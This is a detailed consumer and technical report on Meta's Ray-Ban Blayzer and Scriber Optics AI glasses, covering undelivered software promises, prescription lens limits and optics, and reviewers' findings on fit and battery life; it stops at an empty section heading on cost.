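# Meta's Ray-Ban AI glasses for prescription wearers

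## What Meta announced in March 2026 and what it delivered

On 31 March 2026, Meta and EssilorLuxottica, the French-Italian eyewear group that owns Ray-Ban, announced two models of AI glasses for people who wear prescription lenses: Ray-Ban Meta Blayzer Optics and Ray-Ban Meta Scriber Optics. "AI glasses" is Meta's term for spectacles with a camera, microphones, speakers and a voice assistant. The assistant, Meta AI, answers spoken questions and can analyse a picture of whatever the wearer is looking at. Neither model has a display, so the assistant answers aloud.

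Meta's *Introducing Our First AI Glasses Built For Prescriptions* said that the frames "support nearly all prescriptions". It also promised that wearers would "soon" be able to log food by voice or photo and hear summaries of WhatsApp chats.

Meta opened US pre-orders the same day on its own site and Ray-Ban's, with prices starting at $499. Opticians in the US and some other countries were due to have the frames from 14 April. EssilorLuxottica (2026) gave a starting price of €469 and named 18 countries, mostly in Europe, for the first release, with Brazil, Mexico and India to follow later in the year.

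EssilorLuxottica made a weaker claim than Meta's "nearly all". It wrote in a stock exchange release that the frames take "a wide range of lens designs" and so suit "far more prescription wearers". Meta acknowledged that many owners of its earlier models already had prescription lenses, but these were the first AI glasses with a frame the companies had designed around such lenses.

### How to read a prescription

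A prescription gives the lens power each eye needs in diopters (D). A 1 D lens focuses parallel light at one metre, and a 2 D lens at half a metre. The first number, the sphere, is the overall correction, with minus for short sight and plus for long sight. The second, the cylinder, is the extra correction for astigmatism, a condition in which the eye bends light more strongly in one direction than in another. The third, the axis, is the angle at which the cylinder is set. A lens written as −4.50 / −2.00 × 180 has a power of −4.50 D along the horizontal and −6.50 D, the sum of sphere and cylinder, along the vertical. It would fall within the ±6 D limit on the Optics frames if that limit applies to the sphere alone, but outside it if the limit applies to the sphere and cylinder together. Prescriptions for progressive lenses also include the "add", the extra plus power for reading in the lower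 part of the lens.

### The hardware and its predecessors

Blayzer is rectangular and comes in Standard and Large, while Scriber is rounder and comes in one size. Both are slimmer than the earlier Ray-Ban Meta frames, and most of the other differences concern fit. The nose pads are interchangeable, an optician can bend the temple tips to the wearer's head, and the hinges open 10 degrees further than usual. A new button starts Meta AI with one press.

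The glasses use second-generation Ray-Ban Meta (Gen 2) electronics. EssilorLuxottica lists a 12-megapixel camera, 3K video and six microphones. The speakers sit in the frame near the ears and leave the ear canal open, so wearers can still hear their surroundings. Wearers have to pair the glasses with a phone running the Meta AI app, which holds the settings and, in Meta's plan, the food log.

By then, Meta and EssilorLuxottica had been selling camera glasses for almost five years. Their first pair, Ray-Ban Stories, came out in 2021 and was mainly a camera with speakers. Meta unveiled the first Ray-Ban Meta glasses in September 2023 and put them on sale on 17 October, according to Meta's *Ray-Ban* (2023). This model introduced the AI features. Gen 2 arrived in September 2025 at $379, and Meta said its battery lasted up to twice as long. The starting price of the Optics frames was $120 higher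 than Gen 2's at launch.

Besides lending the Ray-Ban name, EssilorLuxottica runs many of the shops that sell the glasses, including LensCrafters, Sunglass Hut and Vision Express, and supplies other opticians through a wholesale network. Meta has no comparable chain of opticians, and access to them matters at least as much as the electronics for a product that needs an eye test and a lens cut to order.

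On 23 September 2026, less than six months after the Optics announcement, Meta introduced a third generation of its Ray-Ban glasses. Schoon (2026), in *Meta launches audio-only glasses and Gen 3 Ray-Ban with slimmer designs*, reported that they have a thinner frame and longer battery life, and that Meta also launched a line of glasses without a camera.

The March announcement also covered Meta Ray-Ban Display, a separate model with a small screen in the lens and a wristband that detects finger movements. Several of the announced features, such as writing a message with a finger on any surface, belong to that model and not to the Optics frames.

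### From question to answer

ZenML's *Edge AI Architecture for Wearable Smart Glasses with Real-Time Multimodal Processing* (2025) describes in detail what happens between a wearer's question and the assistant's answer. It is a software vendor's summary of a talk by the Meta engineer Alexander Petrescu. The talk predates both the Optics frames and the model that now runs the assistant, so its timings are only a guide. The basic route it describes matches the one in Meta's help pages.

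A wearer can look at a houseplant, say "Hey Meta" and ask what it is. A microcontroller, a small low-power chip in the frame, detects the wake word. The wearer can also start the assistant by holding a finger on the touchpad or, on the Optics frames, by pressing the new button.

While the wearer is still speaking, the system can take a photo, look for text in it and load the models it is likely to need, in parallel with speech recognition. This shortens the wearer's wait without making any of the steps faster. According to ZenML, the system sends sensitive material to a server only after the wearer has finished speaking.

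The glasses then send the question and the picture to the phone, and the Meta AI app forwards them to Meta over the phone's internet connection. Meta says the glasses send a photo to its cloud when the wearer asks about their surroundings. A large model there interprets the question and the picture, and can look up current information such as sports scores. The answer returns through the phone and plays through the glasses' speakers. The wearer can later find the request, image and response under "Chats" in the app. Meta also transcribes recordings of voice requests, according to its *AI GLASSES LEGAL*.

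Petrescu put the average time for the whole trip at under three seconds. A command the glasses can carry out themselves, such as taking a photo, takes less than one second.

The frame can detect its wake word and take a picture on its own, but it needs both the phone and Meta's servers to identify what is in the picture, because a spectacle frame has little room for a large battery or cooling. ZenML reports that the glasses sometimes cannot take a photo and transfer files over Wi-Fi at the same time because the battery cannot supply enough power for both. When the parts get too warm, the system slows them down.

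Meta built live translation to run on the glasses without an internet connection, using language packs that the wearer downloads beforehand. In Meta's *Speaking Our Languages*, the product manager Emerson Qin called fitting a useful model onto the glasses "already a difficult exercise". Because nothing passed through a server, the team also had less data on how the feature performed, and the engineers had to make up for that with constant testing.

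The two promised features would process data in different places. Logging a meal by photo looks like an ordinary visual question, which would send the picture to Meta's servers, although Meta did not specify this in March. For WhatsApp summaries, Meta promised to process messages "on-device" and keep them end-to-end encrypted. That would make the summaries, like translation, an exception to cloud processing, and harder to build than a food log that relies on the cloud.

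### The promised software

Meta said wearers would be able to log food by taking a quick photo of a meal or describing it aloud. Meta AI would extract "key nutrition details" and add them to a log in the phone app. Over time, it would use the log to give personal advice. A wearer could ask what to eat for more energy, for example, and get an answer that took past meals and goals into account. Meta limited the feature to adults in the US. Owners of Ray-Ban Meta and Oakley Meta glasses would get it "soon", and owners of the Display model later in the summer. In a longer version of the announcement, Meta added that the glasses would one day recognise and log food without a prompt, but it gave no date.

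The WhatsApp feature was to go first to Meta's Early Access Program, in which owners volunteer to try features before general release. A member could say "Hey Meta, catch me up on my messages" and hear a short summary of a group chat, or ask for a detail, such as what a friend had suggested for dinner.

Someone who read only EssilorLuxottica's release could have thought that food logging and message summaries were ready. The company wrote that "with today's announcement" the partners were expanding what Meta AI could do, and it listed both features without mentioning a wait. Journalists at the time understood Meta's wording correctly, and UploadVR's *Meta Glasses Getting Nutrition Tracking, WhatsApp Summaries, Display Recording & More* described both features as still to come.

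Meta's *AI glasses release notes* (2026), which list the new functions in each software version, are the best evidence of what Meta delivered. In late July 2026, the latest version listed was version 26, which began to reach owners in the week of 29 June. The table compares the software promises of 31 March with the release notes.

| Promise of 31 March 2026 | Timing Meta gave | Delivery on record |
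|---|---|---|
| Handwriting input for all owners of the Display model | "in the coming weeks" | Week of 14 May |
| Recording of the in-lens display | Spring | Week of 14 May, in English in the US |
| Walking directions across the US on the Display model | May | Week of 14 May |
| Live translation in 20 languages | Summer | Week of 29 June, with 14 new languages |
| Nutrition tracking for US adults | "soon"; Display model later in the summer | None |
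| WhatsApp summaries for the Early Access Program | "soon" | None |

Meta kept the first four promises roughly on time, so the two gaps are more significant than they would be for a company that is always late.

Versions 24 to 26 added many other features to the glasses without a display. In April, Meta added AI tools for editing photos. In May, it improved pictures taken in snow and added "autocapture", which records moments of an outing and cuts them into a highlight video. The June version added a battery saver, group voice chats on WhatsApp, and a feature that makes the person opposite easier to hear. The closest feature to a message summary was "Recall email", released in May, which lets Meta AI read the wearer's emails aloud in English in the US and Canada. Meta had promised on-device processing for WhatsApp but did not claim it for this email feature.

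Meta is very unlikely to have made the food log generally available before July. The release notes list neither it nor chat summaries, although they do cover early-access features and features that run mainly in the phone app. Autocapture, for example, appears with an "Early Access" label, and the photo-editing tools run in the app. In July, Meta's help page of example commands for the glasses also had nothing about logging a meal or summarising a chat. Meta may still have switched a feature on for a small group of testers without announcing it.

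There is less evidence of what Meta delivered after July. On 29 July Meta updated the Display model, which was supposed to get nutrition tracking that summer. Meta's post gave "is this a good source of fiber?" as an example of a question for the assistant, but that question is about one food and the answer isn't logged. Bonggolto, in *Ray-Ban Meta glasses update makes them more useful on the go*, lists the features of the later version 28 as spoken walking directions, Spatial Audio (a wider stereo effect that works on the Optics frames), support for Mandarin and better protection against tampering with the camera. The article is undated, but Hall (2026), in *Ray-Ban Meta glasses get a genuinely useful upgrade*, reported the arrival of hands-free walking directions on 7 October, so version 28 probably dates from about then. Bonggolto mentions neither a food log nor WhatsApp summaries.

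Nutrition tracking has no confirmed release in the US or anywhere else, more than eight months after Meta promised it "soon". The same is true of WhatsApp summaries, even within the Early Access Program. Version 27, or an update after version 28, may have included one or both, so neither feature should be described as cancelled. Someone who bought the frames in April for nutrition tracking still didn't have it at the end of June, and very probably didn't have it in October either.

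Wearers can partly replace the promised food log by connecting a fitness app to Meta AI. The assistant can then use the last 30 days of data, including nutrition, according to Meta's *How to connect and use fitness apps with AI glasses*. But another app has to collect that data first, a chore the promised feature was meant to spare wearers.

### The move to Muse Spark

While the two features had yet to appear, Meta replaced the model behind the assistant with Muse Spark, the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, its AI research division. *Meta Ray-Ban Display Glasses get a long-awaited AI upgrade* (Mukherjee, 2026) reports that Meta introduced Muse Spark in April 2026 and soon began a gradual rollout to Ray-Ban Meta and Oakley Meta glasses. Android Central's *Meta's Muse Spark arrives on AI Glasses Gen 1* reports that both the first and second generations would get it, so the new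 assistant did not require new hardware.

When Meta launched a cheaper line under its own name in June, it wrote that Muse Spark was available on Ray-Ban Meta glasses in the US and Canada (Meta, 2026). The release notes list Muse Spark under version 26. The Display model did not get it until 29 July, according to Android Authority's *Meta Ray-Ban smart glasses are getting smarter* (2026).

Meta promised smarter answers and better interpretation of what the camera sees. Mukherjee describes the older assistant as decent at playing music and less impressive when asked about something in front of the wearer. The Optics frames went on sale on 14 April, before Meta had finished the rollout, so a review from that spring may well describe the older assistant. Its complaints about wrong answers may no longer hold, though its verdict on comfort or lenses still applies. In June, Meta named only two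 countries for Muse Spark, while EssilorLuxottica was selling the frames in 18, so a buyer in Paris or Milan could pay €469 and get a weaker assistant than a buyer in Toronto.

The July update is the latest firm confirmation that Muse Spark runs the assistant, and it is harder to establish whether it still does in December 2026. The model runs on Meta's servers, so the company can replace it without changing the frame, and an owner might notice only that the answers had changed.

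## Which prescriptions the frames can take

On the day of the announcement, a reporter for The Verge asked Meta what it meant by "nearly all prescriptions". Meta spokesperson Albert Aydin answered that the range for Blayzer and Scriber was "unrestricted", but that customers should check whether their retailer had limits. Meta's own online shop sold lenses only from −6 to +6 D, as Song reported in *Meta launches new ‘prescription optimized’ smart glasses* (2026), and anyone with a stronger prescription had to take the frames to an optician. At launch, "nearly all" therefore described the prescriptions an optician might be able to fit, and Meta itself sold no stronger lenses than before.

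Meta has since replaced "unrestricted" with a numerical range. Its current buyers' guide, *Prescription AI glasses*, gives −12.00 to +6.00 D and still describes this as "nearly all prescriptions". The online shop now sells lenses across the whole range, a change Meta probably made in the autumn of 2026. In June, Meta still stopped at −6 D for online orders of its own-brand glasses, and in September Rosenberg (2026), in *How to Get Prescription Lenses for Your Meta Glasses*, gave the shop's limit as ±6 D. Rosenberg runs a company that sells rival lenses for these frames and may have been slow to notice a change.

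The cheaper, ordinary Gen 2 frames take the same range of prescriptions as the Optics frames, as does the Oakley Meta HSTN, a similar model under another EssilorLuxottica brand. Buyers who choose the Optics frames over the Gen 2 are therefore paying more for a better fit.

Accounts of the earlier limits differ slightly. Song put them at ±6 D for Ray-Ban Meta and ±4 D for the Display model. Android Central's *Meta glasses are failing people like me*, written in autumn 2025, gave −6 to +4 D for Ray-Ban Meta and the HSTN. Meta may have raised the upper limit between the two accounts, or the two writers may have consulted different shops.

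The current figures in the table come from Meta's *How to order prescription lenses for AI glasses*. "Total power" is Meta's term for sphere plus cylinder.

| Model | Total power, late 2026 | Earlier limit |
|---|---|---|
| Blayzer Optics and Scriber Optics | −12.00 to +6.00 D | ±6.00 D in Meta's shop at launch |
| Other Ray-Ban Meta frames, except the Gen 3 Aviator | −12.00 to +6.00 D | ±6.00 D, or −6.00 to +4.00 D |
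| Ray-Ban Meta Gen 3 Aviator | −6.00 to +4.00 D | New in September 2026 |
| Oakley Meta HSTN | −12.00 to +6.00 D | −6.00 to +4.00 D in autumn 2025 |
| Meta Glasses (own brand) | −12.00 to +2.25 D | −6.00 to +2.25 D in Meta's shop in June 2026 |
| Meta Ray-Ban Display | −4.00 to +4.00 D, single vision only | The same |

The Aviator is one of two new styles in the third generation (Bell, 2026, *Ray-Ban Meta Gen 3 hands-on*). Its narrow prescription range means the newest hardware can be the wrong choice for someone who needs strong lenses. Meta gives no range for the Oakley Meta Vanguard, a sports model with a single shield-shaped lens, and leaves its prescriptions to certified retailers.

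### Adding sphere and cylinder

Meta's *AI glasses for prescription wearers*, an older guide to the Optics frames, applied the ±6 D limit to a lens's total power. A lens written as −5.00 / −1.50 has a sphere of −5.00 D, which is within that limit, but its total power is −6.50 D, so Meta's shop would have refused it. The shop would also have refused the −4.50 / −2.00 lens in the earlier example. Both lenses are well within the current limit of −12 D.

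For short-sighted people, the sum is a sensible measure because it gives the strongest power anywhere in the lens, but it ignores the axis. At axis 180, the extra −1.50 D acts vertically, where a spectacle lens is short, so the edge stays fairly thin. At axis 90, it acts across the width of the lens and thickens the outer edge.

The rule is less clear for long-sighted people. A lens of +7.00 / −2.00 adds up to +5.00 D and seems to qualify, although its power in one direction is +7 D. Prescribers can also write the same lens with a plus cylinder, as many ophthalmologists do. It is then +5.00 / +2.00, with the axis turned by 90 degrees, and adds up to +7.00 D, which is out of range. Notation also matters for strong minus lenses. A lens of −11.00 / −2.00 is too strong at −13 D, but written as −13.00 / +2.00 it adds up to −11 D. Meta doesn't say which notation its formula assumes, so anyone with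 astigmatism and a prescription near either limit should ask the retailer before ordering.

Meta has also published two conflicting rules for its own-brand *Adventurer* frame. The specifications limit total power to between −12.00 and +2.25 D. Further down, Meta applies the same limits to the sphere alone and allows up to 6 D of cylinder in addition. A −10.00 / −4.00 lens has a total power of −14.00 D, so it meets only the second rule.

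### Why strong lenses are hard to fit

A lens for short sight is thin in the middle and thick at the edge. At a distance r from its centre, a curved surface with radius of curvature R has moved away from flat by about r²/(2R). The power of that surface is (n − 1)/R, where n is the refractive index, a measure of how strongly the material bends light. Combining the two gives the extra thickness at the edge:

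t ≈ r²|F| / (2(n − 1))

Here F is the power of the lens in diopters, and r and t are in metres. For a −6 D lens in ordinary plastic with an index of 1.50, the extra thickness 25 mm from the centre is 0.025² × 6 / (2 × 0.50), or 3.75 mm. This adds to the centre thickness, which is typically one or two millimetres.

| Lens power | Index 1.50 | Index 1.59 | Index 1.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 D | 3.75 mm | 3.2 mm | 2.8 mm |
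| −10 D | 6.25 mm | 5.3 mm | 4.7 mm |
| −12 D | 7.5 mm | 6.4 mm | 5.6 mm |

Meta sells lenses in three materials. It recommends 1.50 plastic for prescriptions up to ±2 D, 1.59 polycarbonate up to ±4 D, and the 1.67 material for anything stronger. The 1.67 material is the most expensive, and it removes about a quarter of the thickness that a prescription adds to a 1.50 plastic lens. A −12 D lens at 1.67 is therefore still much thicker than a −6 D lens in 1.50 plastic.

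The size of the frame matters too, because thickness grows with the square of the distance from the optical centre. That centre has to sit in front of the pupil, which in most frames is closer to the nose than the middle of the lens. Meta's *Blayzer Optics (Gen 2)* lists lenses 50 mm wide with a 19 mm bridge for the Standard size, and 54 mm with a 22 mm bridge for the Large. The middles of the lenses are therefore 69 mm apart in the Standard and 76 mm in the Large. A wearer whose pupils are 63 mm apart, a common adult distance, needs each optical centre moved inwards from the middle of the lens by 3 mm in the Standard and 6.5 mm in the Large. The outer edge of the lens is then 28 mm from the optical centre in the Standard and 33.5 mm in the Large.

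A −6 D lens at index 1.67 is 3.5 mm thicker at its outer edge than at its centre in the Standard, and 5.0 mm thicker in the Large. At −12 D, the differences are 7 mm and 10 mm. Meta accepts both prescriptions in both sizes, but the heavier look may surprise someone who chose the Large for its style. The thick outer edge is also beside the hinge, where it can get in the way of the folding arm. For ordinary glasses, an optician would steer a customer with either prescription towards a small frame.

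In a lens for long sight, the extra thickness is at the centre, but the formula gives the same amount as for a short-sight lens of equal power. So thickness alone doesn't explain why Meta goes to −12 D for short sight but only +6 D for long sight, or why its own-brand glasses stop at +2.25 D. Meta doesn't tell buyers the reason for the difference.

Other companies accept stronger prescriptions. Android Central reported that Solos, a maker of rival smart glasses, offered −15 to +10 D using high-index lenses. The article's writer, whose prescription was outside Meta's 2025 range, ordered lenses for an Oakley Meta HSTN from Lensology, a British firm that sends out lenses for customers to fit themselves. Lensology took the order, but the article appeared before the lenses arrived, so it doesn't report how well they worked.

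The Display model's right lens contains a waveguide, a transparent layer that carries the image from a tiny projector to the eye. An optician cannot swap that lens, so the factory bonds the prescription to it. UploadVR reported a limit of ±4 D on the total prescription and 4 D on the cylinder. If the wearer's prescription changes, they need a new pair of glasses.

### Progressive lenses and prism

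Many people over about 45 need reading correction, such as the reading addition ("add") in a progressive lens. *Application of big-data for epidemiological studies of refractive error* (Moore, Loughman and colleagues, 2021) analysed 134 million lenses from a European manufacturer and found that 37% had a reading addition. The claim that a frame takes "nearly all prescriptions" would be hard to justify if it could not take these lenses.

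Meta says the Optics frames take progressive lenses. The main requirement is height, because the eye moves down through a corridor of changing power. Designs commonly need around 14 to 18 mm between the pupil and the bottom of the lens. The Standard Blayzer lens is 33 mm high, which leaves 16.5 mm below its midline, or slightly more if the pupil sits above it. That is enough for many designs, but not for those with the longest corridors. The Large, at 39 mm, has more room. A very short-sighted person over 50 may have to choose between a thinner edge in the Standard and a larger reading area in the Large.

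Meta's formula for total power leaves out the reading addition. A long-sighted wearer with +4.50 D for distance and an addition of +2.00 D has +6.50 D at the bottom of the lens, but the total power by Meta's formula is only +4.50 D, so the lens should qualify.

Meta asks for a valid prescription and the distance between the pupils for an online order. An optician fitting progressives would also mark the height of each pupil while the customer wears the frame, because a reading area a few millimetres too low forces the wearer to tilt their head back. This is a good reason to buy progressives in person, even when the prescription is well within the online range.

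Some prescriptions also include prism, which shifts the image sideways or vertically to help people whose eyes don't line up and who might otherwise see double. One prism diopter moves the image by 1 cm at a distance of 1 m. The lens has to be thicker on one side to produce this shift. In a 50 mm lens with a refractive index of 1.67, four prism diopters add about 3 mm to that side, whatever the sphere and cylinder are.

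According to Rosenberg, Meta's lens service does not offer prism. Rosenberg's company does, so the claim also promotes its own service, but Meta's description of its range doesn't mention prism either, listing only short and long sight, astigmatism and progressives. Someone who needs a small prism could therefore be unable to order from Meta even with a total power close to zero, though an optician may still be able to fit the lens.

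Strong lenses can also produce unwanted prism if their optical centres don't line up with the pupils. The amount of prism equals the error in centimetres multiplied by the lens power, so a 2 mm error with a −10 D lens gives 2 prism diopters, five times as much as with a −2 D lens. Measuring the distance between the pupils at home is therefore riskier for customers with the strong prescriptions that Meta has just started to cover.

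### How many people fall outside the range

Eyesight surveys mostly use the spherical equivalent, which is the sphere plus half the cylinder, whereas Meta adds the whole cylinder. The −5.00 / −1.50 lens has a spherical equivalent of −5.75 D, which is within ±6 D, but its total by Meta's method is −6.50 D, which was outside the launch limit. Survey figures therefore tend to understate how many short-sighted people that limit excluded.

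Moore and colleagues compared their lens sales with European population surveys. Of 62,393 surveyed adults with an average age of 60, 2.71% had a spherical equivalent of −6 D or stronger, and 5.37% had +3 D or more. Among lenses sold with a reading addition, the shares were 3.95% and 9.98%. Strong minus lenses were about twice as common in the sales records as among surveyed adults of matching age, presumably because people with good eyesight don't buy glasses. Lens sales are the better measure here because Meta's phrase was "nearly all prescriptions".

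The study's data don't extend to the current limits of −12 and +6 D, but they allow a rough estimate of how many adults fall outside them. In the surveys, 10.8% of adults were at −3 D or beyond and 2.7% were at −6 D or beyond, so the share fell to a quarter over three diopters. If it kept falling at that rate, about 0.2% would be beyond −12 D. The same method gives about 0.5% beyond +6 D, for a total of 0.7% of adults. The equivalent calculation for lenses with a reading addition gives about 1.5%. The true shares may be higher, since some eye diseases produce extreme prescriptions.

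On these figures, the present range covers about 98–99% of European prescriptions, before any exclusions for prism, so "nearly all" is a fair description. It was a more generous description of the range in Meta's shop at launch, when the ±6 D limit excluded roughly 3% of surveyed adults and 5% of lenses with a reading addition. Most of the people still excluded are long-sighted, because Meta doubled the minus limit to −12 D but left the plus limit at +6 D.

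The wider minus range matters far more in East Asia. Kawasaki, Matsuoka and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution and Time Trends of Refractive Errors in Japanese Spectacle Wearers*, studied 4.5 million customers aged 6 to 35 at a Japanese chain of opticians. By age 30, the median customer had a spherical equivalent of about −3.5 D, whereas the average in the European lens data was close to zero. They also cite a study in which about 10% of Japanese adults aged 35 to 59 had high myopia (strong short sight). A limit of −6 D would have excluded roughly that share of the age group in Japan, where Meta sells the glasses.

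Estimates of how common high myopia is in the US vary widely. *High Myopia Prevalence across Racial Groups in the United States* covers four studies with 19,267 participants. Prevalence ranged from 0.9% of Black participants in Baltimore to 11.8% of Chinese participants in another study. Among white Americans, it was 1.8% in one study and 5.4% in another. Part of that gap may come from different methods, since the study with the lower figure measured the right eye, while the other used the worse eye and relied on an automatic instrument.

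Studies also define high myopia differently. *Prevalence and related factors of high myopia among adults* used a threshold of −6 D and found high myopia in 3.85% of people aged 50 and over in the Chinese province of Fujian. It cites a review in which more than a third of the studies that gave a definition had used −5 D. A figure for "high myopia" may therefore include people whose prescriptions are weaker than −6 D.

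### What changed in the frame

The Optics frames support the same prescription range as other Gen 2 glasses, so the case for them depends on how well they fit. UploadVR wrote at launch that the existing Ray-Ban Meta glasses were arguably not comfortable enough to be someone's only pair.

The wider-opening hinges reduce the pressure on the sides of a wide head. According to Song, Meta had already used them on the Display model, but not on ordinary Ray-Ban Meta glasses. Each pair comes with several sets of nose pads, and an optician can bend the temple tips, which curve behind the ears, to stop the glasses sliding down. The British optometrists' publication OT (2026) described the models as "optical-first", and opticians expect to make all these adjustments on an ordinary frame.

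A frame's fit matters more as the lens gets stronger, because the effect of a lens depends on its distance from the eye. If a frame slips 3 mm forward, a −10 dioptre (D) lens acts like one of about −9.7 D, by the formula F/(1 − dF), where F is the lens power and d is the forward movement in metres. Prescriptions come in steps of 0.25 D, so the wearer loses slightly more than one step of correction. A −2 D lens that slips by the same amount loses about 0.01 D, which is too little to notice. With progressives, the reading area also moves down when the frame slides down the nose.

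Meta lists the Blayzer frame at 49.2 g in Standard and 52 g in Large. The own-brand Adventurer weighs 53.8 g and 54.8 g in the same sizes. This three-to-five-gram difference is small, and thick lenses could easily cancel it out, so reviewers' trials are a better guide to comfort than the listed weights.

### Adding lenses after purchase

Many buyers will get the frame first and the lenses later. UK buyers who order an Optics frame from Meta's site have to do this, because it ships with temporary lenses that are unsuitable for daily wear. These customers are limited by the prescriptions their optician can fit, not by the range of Meta's online lens service.

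Meta says the manufacturer's warranty on Ray-Ban Meta glasses, including the Optics frames, remains valid only if an EssilorLuxottica certified retailer adds the lenses. Someone whose prescription is too strong for those retailers to fill can go to an independent specialist, but loses the warranty on a frame that costs at least $499.

Meta set easier terms for Meta Glasses, the own-brand line it launched in June 2026 at $299. Under its Rx Lens Swap scheme, owners can have any optician add prescription lenses without voiding the warranty, and Meta replaces the frame for free if it breaks during the work. According to Rosenberg, the cover lasts one year, applies only if a licensed optician or optical laboratory fits the lenses, and excludes Ray-Ban Meta.

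The cheaper line also has several of the features that distinguished the Optics frames in March: over-extension hinges, adjustable temple tips and a button for the assistant. Its nose pads bend in three directions instead of coming in interchangeable sets. For short-sighted buyers, Meta Glasses have the same −12 D limit, allow more freedom in choosing an optician and cost $200 less. The Ray-Ban frames remain the better fit for long-sighted buyers who need more than +2.25 D, which Meta Glasses cannot take. In the European surveys, at least 5.37% of adults were above that limit, since that many needed +3 D or more.

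## Fit, battery life and cost in reviewers' trials

At launch, Meta called the Optics frames the most comfortable glasses it had ever designed and aimed them at all-day wear. Five reviewers have since worn a pair as their everyday glasses for one week to about a month.

Three of the reviewers wore the rounder Scriber. Karissa Bell used it as a main pair for two weeks for Engadget's *Ray-Ban Meta Optics review* (June 2026) and scored it 7.4 out of 10. Hamish Hector's trial, in TechRadar's *After three weeks wearing the Meta Ray-Ban Scriber Optics*, included a honeymoon in Tenerife. In *Meta Ray-Ban Scriber Optics Gen 2 review*, Lynch (2026) felt ready to wear smart glasses every day after about a month.

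The other two had the rectangular Blayzer. Rik Henderson wore it for T3's *I wore Ray-Ban Meta Optics for a week*. Colin Hughes, a former BBC producer who uses a wheelchair and campaigns for accessible technology, bought a pair in London and gave them five stars out of five in Aestumanda's *Ray-Ban Meta Blayzer Optics review*. Both pairs had varifocals, the British name for progressive lenses.

| Review | Frame | Length of trial | Fit | Battery |
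|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engadget (Bell) | Scriber | Two weeks | Slipped less with high-bridge nose pads | Well over 8 hours of mixed use |
| TechRadar (Hector) | Scriber | Three weeks | Comfortable for hours on end | No figure |
| Lynch | Scriber | About a month | Good enough for daily wear | "Solid" |
| T3 (Henderson) | Blayzer | One week | More comfortable than many other smart glasses | All day with light use |
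| Aestumanda (Hughes) | Blayzer | About a week before a second fitting, several days after | Slid at first, then stayed in place | Dependable in ordinary use |

### Slipping and the second fitting

Nearly every earlier pair of Ray-Ban Meta glasses had slid down Bell's nose. Bell replaced the Scriber's "universal fit" nose pads with the high-bridge pads included in the box and noticed the difference at once. Bell never had an optician bend the temple tips. The wider-opening hinges also helped, and the frame didn't press around the ears as many others do.

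Hughes's earlier Ray-Ban Meta frames had all slipped, and the usual remedy was stick-on nose pads and silicone sleeves that lasted two or three weeks. The Blayzer was supposed to fix this. Hughes ordered a pair at a branch of the optician David Clulow and collected it two weeks later, after a brief adjustment, but it began to slide within minutes. Hughes has limited hand movement and can't push glasses back up, so Hughes has to ask someone else for help when they slip.

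Hughes put up with this for a week and considered a refund before going back. Hughes had already fitted the largest nose pads, and a member of staff now heated and bent the arms several times, checking the fit after each change. Hughes then spent a few hours out in warm weather, going over slopes, dropped kerbs and speed bumps, and the glasses didn't slide once.

The fitting was therefore the only change needed to make the same frame work for the same wearer. Customers who order online get the nose pads but no help from an optician. Hector thought wearers could shape the temple tips at home, but Bell and Henderson both wrote that a Meta store or an optician should do it. With a $499 frame, having it done professionally is safer.

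Weight seems to matter less for slipping than the nose pads do. Hughes compared the Blayzer, at about 49 g, with an earlier Ray-Ban Meta Wayfarer at 51 g, and a two-gram difference can hardly explain the change in slipping. Bell later tested the Fury, a 60 g frame from Meta's own-brand line, for Engadget's *Meta Glasses review*. It has adjustable nosepieces and didn't slip much either, but it left deep dents in the sides of Bell's nose, and a ridge along each arm pressed on the head after a few hours.

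These findings come from only five reviewers. Meta supplied Bell's pair, Henderson accepted an offer of a trial, and only Hughes describes paying. TechRadar, T3 and Shortlist (which ran Lynch's review) also share a publisher, Future. Hughes's verdict deserves the most weight because Hughes had paid for the glasses, had nearly asked for a refund and could not compensate for a bad fit by hand.

The trials provide little evidence about strong lenses. Bell's prescription is not especially strong, Henderson's is light for distance, and Hector and Hughes don't give theirs. A −10 D lens is heavier than a weaker one, and vision through it suffers more when the frame slips, so someone who needs one can't assume the same results.

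Most comfort comparisons are with other smart glasses. Bell called the Scriber probably the most comfortable pair of Ray-Ban Meta glasses so far, and Meta's claim covers only glasses that Meta designed. Ordinary plastic glasses often weigh 25 to 35 g, well below the Blayzer's 49 g. To measure how the difference affects wearers, researchers would have to give people both kinds of frame with identical lenses and record slippage, pressure marks, headaches and hours of wear. Nobody appears to have published such a study of the Optics frames. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much side vision their thick arms block either, which matters for drivers and cyclists.

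### Battery life in use

Meta rates the Optics frames at "over 8 hours" on a charge and other Gen 2 frames at "up to 8 hours", so the promised improvement could be only a few minutes. Bell easily got well over eight hours with some audio and an occasional question to the assistant. Henderson put the glasses on after getting up and recharged them at bedtime, using the assistant and music on and off in between. Spoken navigation drained them faster, and Hughes warned that heavy video use would too.

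The battery is rated for eight hours, about half a waking day, so when reviewers report that it lasted all day, the glasses sat idle for much of that time. Meta also claims more than eight hours for the Fury, but Bell got about four and a half with music playing fairly steadily. If the Optics frames behave similarly, someone who starts listening at 8 a.m. will have a flat battery by lunchtime.

The charging case holds up to 48 hours of extra power, according to Henderson, but the wearer has to take the glasses off to use it. This is a small nuisance with sunglasses, but someone who can't see clearly without a prescription has to wait while they charge or wear another pair. Henderson notes that the lenses still correct the wearer's vision when the battery is flat, although the assistant stops working.

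Hughes finds that only a partial consolation. Some disabled wearers can't take off the glasses, fold them and put them in the case without help, and a flat battery can cut them off from calls and messages. Software faults can also cut them off. "Hey Meta" and the message announcements sometimes stopped working after a phone or WhatsApp call, and the only fix Hughes found was to remove the glasses, fold them and put them on again.

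No reviewer has had the frames long enough to report on battery ageing. As a rule of thumb, lithium-ion cells lose about a fifth of their capacity over 300 to 500 full charges. Someone who empties the battery every day would reach that point in 10 to 16 months. Eight hours of mixed use would then fall to about 6.4 hours, and four and a half hours of music to about 3.6. Lighter use would slow the decline, but the cell sits inside the frame, so an owner can't easily replace it.

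### The action button

The new button that starts Meta AI is also a shortcut that the wearer can program in the Meta AI app. Meta first put it on the underside of the Oakley Meta Vanguard. On the Optics frames, it is a tiny extra button at the end of the camera control.

Bell hadn't found a convincing use for the button on the Vanguard. On the Scriber, Bell set it to a custom prompt, "read my latest text message". The glasses can announce every message as it arrives, but Bell found that disruptive while talking or concentrating. With the button, Bell could choose when to hear the latest message, without saying "Hey Meta" in front of other people. Bell kept the same setting on the own-brand pair, which suggests that it stayed useful after the novelty wore off.

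The button is of little use to Hughes, who instead needs voice commands that work every time, including one to recover when the assistant stops listening. Hughes also wanted the glasses to detect when to hold back messages, such as during a video call on a laptop, when others on the call can hear a spoken announcement.

### What a pair costs with lenses

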